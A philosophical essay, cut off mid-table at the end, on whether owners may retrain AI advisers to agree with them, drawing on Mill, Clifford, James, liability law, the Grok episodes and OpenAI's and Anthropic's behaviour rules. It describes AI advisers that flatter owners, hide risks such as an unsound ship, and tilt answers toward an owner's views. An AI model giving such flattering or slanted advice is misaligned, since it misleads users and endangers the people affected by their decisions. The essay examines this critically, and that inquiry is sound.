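1. We leave people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty, and a person's choice is evidence that she finds the result desirable or at least bearable.
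2. A man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act.
3. From then on, the fact that he stays is no evidence that slavery suits him, because he can't leave.
4. Regard for liberty therefore gives no reason to uphold the contract. It can't require that he be "free not to be free".

We let people make mistakes partly because they can recognise and correct them. An owner who retrains her AI adviser to agree with her gives up some of that ability, so this reason for leaving her alone doesn't apply to the retraining.

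Part of the analogy is sound. If the joiner used an adviser year after year, that would normally show that its advice suited her. But the retraining ensures that she will like the advice whether or not it is good, so her satisfaction is almost as poor a guide as the slave's staying.

The rest of the comparison is weaker, because a slave loses every choice, whereas the joiner can shut the adviser down tomorrow or ask her bookkeeper instead. If she saved the original weights, she could restore them in an afternoon. But she may never want to, because she would first have to see a reason to do it, and the adviser was the most likely source of one. In business, reasons tend to come from elsewhere, such as an overdrawn account or a blunt remark from a brother, although they may come after she has signed.

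Mill's remedy was also limited. He wanted courts to refuse to enforce the contract, but he did not propose to punish a man who chose to keep obeying his master. Suppose the contractor had offered the joiner a discount for promising never to restore the candid version. Mill's argument would make that promise unenforceable, but it wouldn't give anyone grounds to forbid the retraining.

A few lines later, Mill cited the Prussian philosopher Wilhelm von Humboldt, who held that no engagement involving personal relations or services should bind anyone beyond a limited time. A contractor could put a similar limit on the retraining, so that the adviser returned to its original weights after ninety days unless the owner ordered the change again. The joiner would then regain her means of correction without having to notice she had lost it. She could still order the flattering version again, but she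 would hear the candid adviser's opinion first.

### Consent over time

The joiner consented to flattery when she was thinking about a workshop. By the time the adviser misleads her about a van a year later, she may have forgotten the retraining, and she never considered vans when she ordered it.

On the standard view in medical ethics, consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to give it, nobody coerces her, and she knows the relevant facts. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues apply these conditions to AI assistants in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024). They doubt that accepting the terms at first use can cover all later use, because users can't anticipate every way they will use an assistant. They want developers to find ways to keep respecting users' autonomy without wearing them out with questions. The joiner is better placed than most users, since she knew what she was ordering.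 She met all three conditions for the workshop, but all she knew about the van was that the adviser would lean toward her view on whatever came up.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a more radical reason to doubt that her consent carries over. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that a person's psychological ties to who they will be decades later can become weak, as memories fade and character changes. He imagined a boy who starts smoking even though he knows he may suffer greatly for it in fifty years, because he hardly cares. The boy treats his future self much as he might treat a stranger. Parfit thought we could call this morally wrong as well as imprudent, and that others could have reason to prevent it. On this view, a joiner who arranges for her later self to hear pleasant falsehoods is doing something like what the bank did to its branch managers.

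A year is much shorter than fifty, and people often burden their later selves. A joiner who takes out a ten-year loan binds a later self who might never have signed it, but who sees the repayments leave her account every month and can refinance or sell up. She won't know about the flattery unless she remembers asking for it. The adviser could open every conversation by stating when it was retrained and what she had asked for. Nobody has yet tested whether this reminder would stop the flattery from working on her, but it would at least give her the chance to object.

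If an owner gradually made her adviser flattering by giving low ratings to criticism that annoyed her, she can't appeal to consent, because she never consented to the change.

### Freedom of thought

The joiner can also appeal to human rights law. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may sometimes limit how people express their thoughts, but not the thinking itself, which lawyers place in the *forum internum*, or inner forum. Shaheed (2021), writing as the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, explains in *Freedom of thought* that this protection is absolute, even in a public emergency. If retraining an adviser belongs to the inner forum, no government may interfere with it.

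It is very unclear whether the right covers such tools. Shaheed describes the right as poorly understood and seldom applied. He found only one case in which the UN's Human Rights Committee may have considered it, that of a South Korean prisoner under pressure to renounce his supposed communist views. He suggests that the right may protect against "impermissible alteration" of one's thoughts. The joiner would have to argue that anyone who forces her adviser to be candid is altering her thoughts.

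That argument is hard to win. The Covenant's drafters did not regard moral or intellectual persuasion as coercion, and a candid adviser that tells her the forecast is too high is at most persuading her. She is free to disagree, as she did for weeks.

Shaheed also lists questions for deciding whether an influence amounts to manipulation, including whether the person gave free and informed consent, whether a reasonable person would notice the influence, whether there is an imbalance of power, and whether it does harm. Flattery that the joiner ordered largely meets the test of consent, but it becomes hard to notice once she has forgotten about it. Flattery that a developer adds to a product without telling anyone does badly on nearly all of these tests. Freedom of thought is therefore a stronger basis for users to object to flattery they didn't request than for owners to defend flattery they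 ordered.

It offers the joiner one useful warning. Some of the people Shaheed consulted feared that a state with the power to define the ideal conditions for thinking would use that power to justify propaganda and re-education. A state that defined candour for everyone's adviser would have a similar power, whether or not the adviser belongs to the inner forum.

Other writers defend a broader right, often called cognitive liberty. The American legal scholar Nita Farahany, in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), describes it as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. The German legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argue for a human right to mental self-determination in "Crimes Against Minds" (2014). Much of this work concerns what other people may do to someone's mind. But self-determination also seems to cover what a person does to her own mind, and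 some people who wrote to Shaheed used it to claim a freedom to take mind-altering drugs.

This suits the joiner better than Article 18 does, because it includes changing one's mind for the worse. If she drinks three glasses of wine before she reads the accounts, the wine impairs the judgment she needs to tell when she has had enough, yet hardly anyone thinks the law should stop her. So a right to be wrong evidently covers some things that impair a person's ability to notice her errors. Unlike the wine, which wears off by morning whatever she thinks of it, retraining lasts until somebody undoes it. This is another reason to prefer a version that expires.

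### Is the adviser part of her mind?

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers argued in "The Extended Mind" (1998) that a person's mind can include things outside her head. In their example, Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks the address up in the notebook he always carries. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They add that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. If the joiner's adviser is like the notebook, her brother would be interfering with her mind by restoring the old weights.

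Four features make Otto's case clear. He rarely acts on such matters without the notebook, he can easily consult it, he accepts what he reads automatically, and he wrote it down because he had consciously accepted it at the time. Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that the last of these was necessary. The joiner could easily consult her candid adviser, but she didn't accept its answers automatically. She argued with them and then paid to change them, so the adviser was hardly part of her mind when she ordered the retraining. If a year later she has forgotten the retraining and automatically accepts what the adviser says about the van, it fits the description much better. The theory therefore protects an owner most when she has stopped questioning her adviser, which is also when the adviser is most likely to mislead her.

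The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in the argument. The first is that a device such as a calculator may do part of a person's thinking if that person always carries and uses it. The second, which Gertler finds more contentious, is that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. The joiner needs only the first claim, because her adviser works things out for her more than it stores what she knows.

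If the owner is right that the adviser is part of her mind, she would have a serious complaint against anyone who changed it without her knowledge. But every heavy user of a hosted model would have the same complaint when its developer updated it overnight, and it is hard to believe that a software update can tamper with thousands of minds. Even if she is right, she would have no complaint against people who told her the truth. If Otto writes "51st Street" in his notebook because he wishes the museum were nearer, his friends should leave the notebook alone, but they may tell him that he is walking to the wrong place.

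Users of such systems don't always experience them as part of themselves, either. When the company behind the companion app Replika removed some features in 2023, users said they felt as if they had lost a best friend, or as if their partner had had a lobotomy, according to Manzini and colleagues. They were grieving for somebody else, and the joiner also treated her advisers as separate from herself when she claimed the freedom to choose her counsellors. She could reply that a counsellor can be both somebody else and part of her, since Clark and Chalmers allow that some of a person's beliefs might be embodied in her accountant. But nobody would conclude from this that she may rewrite the accountant.

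### Newspapers, congregations and friends

People already choose much of what shapes their beliefs. They take a newspaper that matches their politics, join a congregation that shares their faith and stop calling friends who irritate them, and the law allows it. Shaheed records complaints about online echo chambers, but these concern the companies that select what people see, often without explaining how. They don't imply that readers have a duty to read more widely.

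An agreeable adviser differs from these influences partly in degree. A newspaper appears once a day and is written without knowledge of the joinery firm, while the adviser has read the firm's accounts and is available at any hour. *The Intercepted Self* (2025), a paper on generative AI and our relation to ourselves, argues that such systems increasingly anticipate our initiatives as well as carrying out our tasks. An agreeable adviser might suggest a third workshop before the joiner had thought of one, and then approve of the idea.

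Other differences look more like differences in kind. A partisan newspaper supports a position, so it will start to annoy a reader who changes sides, and it may call for the resignation of a leader she still likes. The joiner's adviser would agree with her even when she changed her mind. If she went off the second workshop in May, it would praise her caution. A newspaper's rivals can also read it and answer it in public, but nobody else sees the adviser's case for the van. Even the joiner's spineless friends could disagree with her. Manzini and colleagues add that an assistant may be unable to do anything except agree, while its human-like manner gives the impression that it could disagree.

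Still, a fortune-teller who wants repeat business also agrees with the customer, in private and about the customer's own life. Most people think fortune-telling is a waste of money but would not make it a crime. So although these differences from a newspaper make the adviser a worse influence, a person should still be free to choose it.

### Three owners and three accounts of autonomy

*Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation* (2026), a conference paper, examines what makes beliefs genuinely one's own when AI systems help form them. Philosophers have mostly asked this about desires and actions. Their answers need some adapting to apply to an adviser, and they give different results for different owners.

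The joiner chose flattery knowingly, but a café owner ended up with it without choosing it, because she gave every criticism a low rating until her adviser stopped making any. A printer expected to be tempted by flattery, so on the day he installed his adviser, he gave his sister the only password to its weights. He asked her to keep it from him for a year even if he begged for it, as he is now doing after seven months.

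In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked at whether people endorse the desires they act on. He compared three drug addicts. An unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to resist it. A willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. On this account, it doesn't matter how a person acquired the desire.

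In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her acceptance must not result from anything that inhibits reflection, and she must not be deceiving herself.

On relational accounts, a person's autonomy depends on their dealings with other people. Marina Oshana (1998) argued that someone who willingly became a slave would not be autonomous, however sincerely he endorsed his slavery, because others would control his life. Andrea Westlund (2009) held that an autonomous person is ready to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. Manzini and colleagues say relational accounts helped bring about shared decision-making in medicine, where the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient contributes her goals and values.

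| Account | Joiner (chose knowingly) | Café owner (drifted) | Printer (bound himself, wants release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Autonomous if she stands by her wish for agreement | Not autonomous in this until she learns of it and endorses it | Release him if he stands by the new wish, but not if he is ashamed of it |
| Christman | The order was her own, but later beliefs may not be | Autonomous only if she would have accepted the change had she noticed | Depends on what produced the new wish |
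| Relational | Autonomous while others can challenge her and she answers them | The same, but worse off if she has stopped consulting people | Depends on whether he can argue with his sister and get a hearing |

Frankfurt's account is the most favorable to the joiner, but her endorsement of the retraining counts for little if she reaches it by asking the retrained adviser, which will tell her she was right. Christman's conditions address this problem, because a flattering adviser may well inhibit reflection. They also explain why her order can be autonomous even though her later belief about the van isn't. She might reject that belief if she traced it back to the contractor's invoice.

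But Christman's test is hard for anyone else to apply. Most people picked up their politics from their parents without noticing, and an outsider can only guess whether they would have resisted if they had. Relational accounts depend on things outsiders can see, such as whether the joiner still talks to her bookkeeper. But Oshana's version risks letting a critic tell a woman she isn't autonomous because he disapproves of her arrangement, even if she has thought hard about her life.

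The joiner can also argue that she wanted an adviser that would help her act. People who hear every objection to every plan may never start anything. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) describes autonomy without the ability to act as "impotent" and agency without autonomy as empty, and warns that losing either tends to corrode the other. By that standard, an adviser that helps her act on beliefs she would disown helps her only temporarily.

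None of these accounts shows that other people may step in. Mill required only that a person be an adult of ordinary understanding, and someone can meet that standard without being fully autonomous. The joiner meets it, and she chose the flattery after hearing the warnings about the loan. On balance, her right to be wrong seems to cover the retraining. The strongest critics of the retraining have shown that she should be able to discover and undo it, not that anyone may forbid it. The right protects the café owner much less, because she has made no choice for others to override. Someone who sees what has happened should tell her. If she then says that she prefers her adviser as it is, she has made the same choice as the joiner and can claim the same right.

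### Holding the printer to his word

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without following them to his death, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he asks to be let go. When he does ask, they tie him tighter, and few readers blame them. The printer's case is harder to judge because he is thinking clearly, unlike Odysseus under the Sirens' spell.

Parfit described a closer case. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, revocable only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. When he does ask in middle age, Parfit thought, she might reasonably feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that the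 young man no longer existed.

The law seldom goes that far. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an adult in England can refuse a medical treatment in advance, but she can withdraw the refusal at any time while she has capacity. The rules on gambling are stricter, since people in Britain can bar themselves from licensed gambling sites for six months, a year or five years and can't cancel during that time.

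The printer's sister has a reason to return the password and a reason to keep it. He still has a candid adviser to correct him when he makes the request, whereas the joiner no longer had one when she was content a year later. But he also predicted this request and asked his sister not to count it as a reason. She can reasonably ask him what has changed. If the adviser has misjudged four of his last five orders, he has learned something since he gave her the password, and she should return it. If he is only tired of hearing about his overheads, she has good reason to keep it for the remaining five months. He could still download a fresh copy of the model and retrain that, so her refusal would only cause him some delay and embarrassment.

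She shouldn't keep the password from the owner permanently, even if he once asked her to. A lifelong commitment to a candid adviser would take less from him than slavery, since he could ignore the adviser whenever he liked, but Humboldt's objection to engagements without a time limit would still apply. When the year is up, she has to hand over the password. If he uses it to make the adviser agree with him, she may tell him what she thinks of that as often as he will listen.

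## Does the right hold when other people bear the cost of the error?

The joiner, the café owner and the printer would bear most of the consequences of their own mistakes. Other people take advice on decisions that could harm somebody else. *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), a famous argument against comfortable beliefs by the English mathematician William Clifford, describes a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that had often needed repairs. He doubted that the ship was safe, but an overhaul would be expensive. So he told himself that it had come through many storms, that Providence would protect the families on board, and that it was ungenerous to suspect the builders. He sincerely believed the ship was safe by the time it sailed, but it sank in mid-ocean and he collected the insurance.

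Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner's sincerity was no excuse, because he had reached his belief by stifling his doubts and "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had made this voyage and many others safely, though he would not have been found out.

Suppose the shipowner has an AI adviser that has read the repair records and keeps recommending an overhaul. He pays a contractor to retrain it until it describes the ship as sound, and then he stops worrying. Clifford's original owner talked himself out of his doubts gradually, and nobody else could say when he had done it, but this owner has a dated invoice showing that he ordered the change while he still had doubts. The contractor may also have the instructions and training examples, and if anyone kept the original weights,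 an investigator could run the earlier model to see what it would have advised.

The adviser's flattery can also spread further than the owner's own reassurances would. If the captain asks the same adviser whether the ship is fit for the crossing, it will probably say yes.

An owner who had only given low ratings to warnings about the hull would be closer to Clifford's original, and would have no invoice.

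### James's reply

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), answered Clifford by defending a right to believe some things without enough evidence. He limited this right to what he called genuine options that evidence can't settle. An option is genuine when both possibilities seem real to the person choosing, the choice is unavoidable, and a lot depends on it. His main example was religious faith, where he thought waiting for proof meant losing whatever good the faith would have brought.

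The shipowner doesn't qualify, because a surveyor could have settled whether the hull was sound, and the ship could have stayed in port until he finished. James held that in dealing with the physical world we are "recorders, not makers, of the truth".

He was more willing to accept beliefs that help make themselves true. Someone who assumes that a new acquaintance will like her is friendlier, and so more likely to be liked. This helps the joiner's case a little, since an owner who believes in her second workshop may win customers that a gloomy one would lose, but her confidence has no effect on whether a plank is rotten.

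James also limited the right to cases where the believer bears the risk. In the preface to *The Will to Believe and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy*, the collection that reprinted the essay, he explained that he had defended a person's right to indulge "his personal faith at his personal risk". Clifford's shipowner did not meet this condition, because he stayed on land while his passengers bore the risk.

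Not all of James's own examples meet this condition. He imagined a train full of passengers who let a few robbers loot it because each is afraid to resist alone. If they trusted one another to rise together, he argued, the robbery would fail. He may be right, but a man who leaps up because he trusts the others to join him could get the passenger beside him shot. James showed that shared ventures need trust that goes beyond the evidence, but he didn't say how much risk one believer may impose on the rest.

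### From the joiner to the head of government

Clifford would not have excused the joiner either. He thought that no belief is a private matter, because careless believers teach the people around them to lie. If I believe things because they are pleasant, he argued, my friend will learn to tell me pleasant things. The joiner has gone further by hiring a contractor to make her adviser tell her pleasant things, and the contractor may now offer the service to other firms.

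Mill answered this kind of objection in *On Liberty*. He admitted that people who harm themselves nearly always affect others, but thought society could tolerate indirect and uncertain harm for the sake of freedom. He allowed society to step in when someone breaks a "distinct and assignable obligation" to another person or creates a definite risk of damage. If a man's extravagance leaves him unable to pay his debts, Mill would punish him for failing his creditors, not for the extravagance. He would punish nobody simply for being drunk, but would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty.

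The risk of the joiner's loan falls mostly on her. If the firm fails, her bookkeeper will lose his job, but she owes him wages and notice, not a successful business. But she might also ask the retrained adviser whether the workshop's dust extractor will last another winter. Her workers will breathe whatever dust it fails to catch, and she has a duty to keep them reasonably safe, so she has no right to an adviser that tells her what she hopes to hear on that question. Yet retraining the adviser to be agreeable about the loan may also have made it agreeable about the extractor.

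A father who asks whether his daughter's fever needs a doctor is deciding for someone who can't overrule him. Mill complained that people treated a man's children as if they were literally part of him, and wrote that nobody should be free to do as he likes "in acting for another". The father may believe what he wants about his own cough, but he has particular reason not to consult a flattering AI about his daughter's fever, because when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, the models' errors rose most on medical questions.

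Company directors manage other people's money, and have usually agreed to do it carefully. A general's soldiers can't resign when they dislike his plan. James praised the courage of commanders like Nelson and Washington, but only because they had first considered everything that might go against them. A general who has trained his adviser to leave those things out has skipped that step. Armies also don't treat a commander's choice of advisers as his private business. In 1917, Brigadier-General John Charteris, intelligence chief to the British commander Douglas Haig, gave him hopeful estimates of how close the German army was to exhaustion. Historians disagree about how much these misled Haig, who was already an optimist. Ministers in London pressed Haig to replace Charteris, and he reluctantly did.

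A head of government can harm more people than any of these, including foreigners and people not yet born.

Mill's example of the policeman, who may drink off duty but not on duty, suggests that the right ends wherever a duty to take care of someone else's interests begins. A general may therefore have an adviser that flatters him about his memoirs, but not about decisions that affect his soldiers. If the right instead shrank gradually as more people were exposed to the error, the father would have more freedom than the general, although a flattering answer could be just as bad for his daughter as for a soldier. A prime minister would also have hardly any right to an agreeable adviser, even about her own garden.

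The case for acting on a breach does grow with the number of people at risk. Nobody would set up an inspectorate for prime ministers' gardens or, probably, for joiners' dust extractors alone, but a government might set one up for ships carrying several hundred people.

A defender of the gradual view could object that duties of care also have unclear limits. For example, it is hard to say whether the joiner owes anything to a supplier who gave her credit because she seemed so confident. That is true, but lawyers already know how to argue about that question.

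### How the law treats chosen ignorance

Criminal law often punishes people only if they knew what they were doing, which gives them a reason not to find out. Courts have responded with the doctrine of wilful blindness. The U.S. Supreme Court extended it to a civil dispute about deep fryers in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011).

The French company SEB had patented a fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent and gave a favourable opinion, and Pentalpha supplied the fryers to American retailers. When SEB sued, Pentalpha argued that it had not known about the patent.

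The Court held that a wilfully blind person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Indifference to a known risk was not enough to make Pentalpha liable, but Pentalpha met both conditions. The Court could think of no reason to keep the lawyer uninformed except to prepare an excuse.

Pentalpha got a reassuring opinion from an honest lawyer by withholding a fact. The shipowner gives his adviser every fact but changes how it judges them, which is at least as deliberate. If he thought the ship was probably unsound when he called the contractor, he seems to meet the Court's test. If he thought it was only a serious possibility, he was reckless instead, which is enough for many offences.

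The owner's best defence would be that the retraining worked, and that by sailing day he believed the ship was sound. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal law, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". Justice Kennedy, who dissented, raised a similar objection to the whole doctrine of wilful blindness. He argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and that how much it deserves blame may depend on why someone chose it. Clifford would judge the owner by what he believed when he ordered the retraining. A prosecutor with the invoice could try the same argument, but it might not succeed.

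Directors can be liable even for less deliberate ignorance. In the 1990s the American health-care company Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud after investigators accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. It paid out about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, approved a settlement and thought it very unlikely that the directors had breached their duty. He did not think that the size of the loss, or their failure to foresee how badly things would go, suggested a breach. But he held that directors must try in good faith to have reporting systems that give them "timely, accurate information" (quoted in McLaughlin and McGovern, 2020).

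In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard, under which directors are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. They can fail by setting up no reporting system, or by setting one up and consciously ignoring it, which keeps them from learning about problems. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. He alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

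No Delaware court appears to have considered a case in which a board paid to make its reporting system give more positive reports. If directors had an AI adviser that summarised their safety reports and retrained it to be more agreeable, they could hardly say they had tried in good faith to get accurate information.

Under both doctrines, people are free to avoid the truth but are liable when something goes wrong. Pentalpha broke no law just by misleading its own lawyer, and Blue Bell's shareholders would have had little to sue over if nobody had fallen ill.

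### Is it enough to pay afterwards?

The economist Steven Shavell, in "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety" (1984), explained why the threat of having to pay damages sometimes fails to make people careful. They may be unable to pay, or may expect to escape being sued. Both reasons apply to the shipowner, who could expect to escape a suit because much of the evidence against him would sink with the ship.

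Suppose a sinking would do £100 million of harm, the chance of one is 1 in 100, and an overhaul that would prevent it costs £500,000. The overhaul is worth paying for, because it avoids an average loss of £1 million. But if the owner's firm is worth only £20 million, he can't lose more than that, so sailing without the overhaul costs him an average of £200,000 in liability, which is £300,000 less than the overhaul.

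Retraining adds a problem that remains even if the owner can pay in full. Suppose his adviser now tells him that the chance of sinking is 1 in 1,000, and he believes it. He expects to pay £100,000 on average, so again he skips the overhaul. Liability makes people careful because they expect to pay for the harm they cause, and the retraining has lowered the amount he expects to pay. Liability could still deter him from ordering the retraining, when he knows the real odds, but only if he thinks that far ahead.

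Compensation cannot bring back dead passengers. Parliament reached that conclusion about real ships while Clifford was working on his essay. According to Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876*, Clifford first presented the essay in 1876 to the Metaphysical Society, a London debating club. That August, after a long campaign by the politician Samuel Plimsoll, the Merchant Shipping Act let officials detain unsafe ships in port. It also made it a crime to send out a ship so unseaworthy that it was likely to endanger lives, unless the owner could prove he had used all reasonable means to make it safe.

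The Act left shipowners free to believe whatever they liked about their ships. Clifford had considered the suggestion that we should judge only the owner's actions, not his beliefs. He agreed that a man who feels certain still has a duty to investigate, but argued that someone who wants a particular answer can't investigate fairly. That is a good reason to have somebody else inspect the hull, but not to regulate what the owner's adviser tells him. Where an outsider can inspect the thing that might kill people, the owner can keep an agreeable adviser without endangering anyone.

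Mill was wary of restricting freedom to prevent crime, since almost any freedom could make some crime easier. For poisons that also had innocent uses, he preferred that sellers record who bought them, how much, and why. Contractors could keep a similar record of the training owners requested. The record would help convict the shipowner, and knowing about it might make him hesitate, but it wouldn't stop people from boarding his ship.

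Some decisions, such as ordering an invasion, can't be inspected the way a ship can in dry dock. The person who orders the invasion may also never face a court.

### Rulers who can't get the truth

In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described what he called the dictator's dilemma. The more power a ruler has over people, the more reason they have to hide what they think of him. He can't tell whether those who praise him are loyal or frightened, and frightening them further makes it harder to find out.

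An AI adviser has no family to protect and no post to lose, but Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in "Spirals of Delusion" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022) that it may leave an autocrat worse informed. Machine-learning systems depend on data, and in an autocracy frightened people produce much of it. Officials inflate their figures and citizens keep their complaints to themselves. A model trained on this data may repeat the comforting picture and make it seem objective, and policies based on it then produce more bad data. The political scientist Eddie Yang makes a related argument in "The Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Censorship systems need examples of what people really think, but repression makes people censor themselves, so the systems work less well where the regime is most repressive.

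This research is about censorship and planning more than personal advisers, and better data could ease the problem. But it suggests that a ruler's AI adviser might come to flatter him even if he never orders it. The engineers who maintain the adviser are as frightened of him as his ministers are, so if it tells him that the war is going badly, they may well retrain it before he asks.

A ruler who ordered this retraining would have a weaker claim than anyone else on the scale, because people in an autocracy did not choose him and can't easily remove him or leave. His subjects would have a complaint even if he were within his legal rights. Hobbes would have said that nobody may force counsel on a sovereign, but that describes only the sovereign's legal position.

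### Grok and its owner

An owner can also pass errors on to the public by adjusting an adviser that the public uses. Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions for millions of people on the social network X. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction for it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it.

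Other changes were deliberate. The New York Times reported in "How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image" (2025) that in July, Grok named misinformation as part of the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it, and a new version named low birth rates, which he often warns about. The newspaper also tested successive versions of Grok on a set of political questions, and found that by July the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions.

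In November 2025, The Guardian and other outlets reported that Grok's replies described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and as having one of the finest minds in history. Many of the replies soon disappeared. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had deliberately worded their questions to draw absurd praise from Grok. This is probably true of some examples, because people competed to get the silliest answer once the first ones had spread, but it is less convincing for plain questions about which man was fitter. Nobody outside the company has shown that xAI trained Grok to praise him, and the praise could have had other causes. In July, users had noticed Grok looking up Musk's own posts before answering questions on controversial subjects, which xAI said it had not intended.

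The praise probably did little harm, since few people will make decisions based on how Musk compares with James. The July changes matter more, because a user who asks about threats to civilisation cannot easily tell that the owner disliked the previous answer. US federal agencies can also use Grok under a September 2025 agreement, so its owner's adjustments could reach officials who never asked for them.

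A right to be wrong can't justify this kind of change, because it protects only a person's own judgment. Musk may hold any opinion he likes about birth rates, but the judgment at stake here is the user's. xAI would have a better argument if it compared itself to a newspaper with a known slant, though that would be an argument about publishing.

### Choosing a leader who takes bad advice

Voters often elect people with poor judgment, and few people think a court should stop them. If a country may choose a leader who listens only to her brother-in-law, it seems it may also choose one who listens to a flattering AI adviser. Shareholders can go further and agree in advance to bear the losses from directors' carelessness. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for it, and Caremark's charter did so. An owner with power over others can therefore argue that those people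 accepted the risk when they chose her, which is close to what James required.

This is the best argument such an owner has, and it works when the people at risk know what they are accepting. Clifford's emigrants did not know, and some of them would have stayed at home if the shipowner had put up a notice on the quay saying that he had paid to have the warnings removed. A candidate could fairly claim voters' permission if she told them before the election that she had trained her adviser to agree with her, but not if she arranged it quietly after taking office.

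Even informed consent covers only the people who can give it. Blue Bell's shareholders could accept a careless board for themselves, but not for the people who bought the ice cream, and an electorate can't consent for the country its leader invades. Delaware also limits what shareholders may excuse. They may accept the risk of bad judgment, but a charter can't protect directors who act in bad faith, which the courts say includes an utter failure to try to stay informed.

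Voters have no such rule to enforce and mostly have to wait for the next election. Their freedom to elect a badly advised leader is a reason for courts not to intervene, but she still has obligations to them. They may reasonably feel cheated if they learn that, before sending their children to war, she had her adviser retrained not to warn her.

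## May developers or governments refuse an owner an agreeable adviser?

The joiner's contractor can retrain her adviser because its weights are on her office computer. If she subscribed to ChatGPT or Claude instead, OpenAI or Anthropic would decide how far it could agree with her. Each company has published a document describing how it wants its models to behave, and the two documents differ on this question.

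### What two developers allow

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives every rule a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Users can't override the rules at the top, most of which prohibit serious harms. The lower rules are defaults. Users, and the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, can override "user-level" defaults explicitly. They can override the weakest rules, called guidelines, by implication. For example, asking for a realistic pirate permits swearing. The rules against lying and sycophancy are user-level, as the blogger Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

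So the joiner could apparently tell ChatGPT in plain words to approve of her plans, and neither rule would prevent it. Choosing a warm personality from the menu would not be enough, because OpenAI promises that customisation and personalisation in its own consumer products will never override anything above guideline level, and the rule against sycophancy is above that level. An instruction saved in her settings could arguably count as either a plain instruction or customisation.

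OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds that users can still explicitly override user-level principles. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users may ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not assume they want one because it thinks they would like to hear it. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who described herself as a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless she explicitly asked for a partisan view.

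Under this rule, the joiner could have agreement because she asked for it, but the café owner should go on hearing criticism because she only showed that it annoyed her.

OpenAI defers to users partly because it wants to avoid paternalism, as Mill did, and it describes its assistant as a tool for empowering them. It explained in March 2026 that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The new Spec, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made.

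The same deference can work against the person receiving the advice. When a business and a user give conflicting instructions, the business's take precedence. Unless a higher rule or OpenAI's usage policies prevented it, a bank could instruct its adviser to favour whatever head office was selling, and the branch managers could not override that. OpenAI trusts that overly restrictive businesses will be "less competitive in an open market". Competition may protect the bank's customers, but the managers can't switch to another adviser without changing jobs.

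Anthropic is stricter. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith rank being ethical, which includes being honest, above being helpful to users, though they want Claude to weigh the two rather than apply the ranking mechanically. Anthropic wants Claude not to tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. A user can still ask for blunter criticism. She can also set up a role-play or have Claude argue one side of a question, because Anthropic applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions and not to performances that both parties understand. Claude could therefore write the joiner the best possible case for a second workshop, but if she then asked whether it believed the sales forecast, it should tell her the truth.

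| What the joiner asks for | OpenAI's rules | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| A warmer manner | Yes | Yes |
| The best case for the workshop | Yes | Yes |
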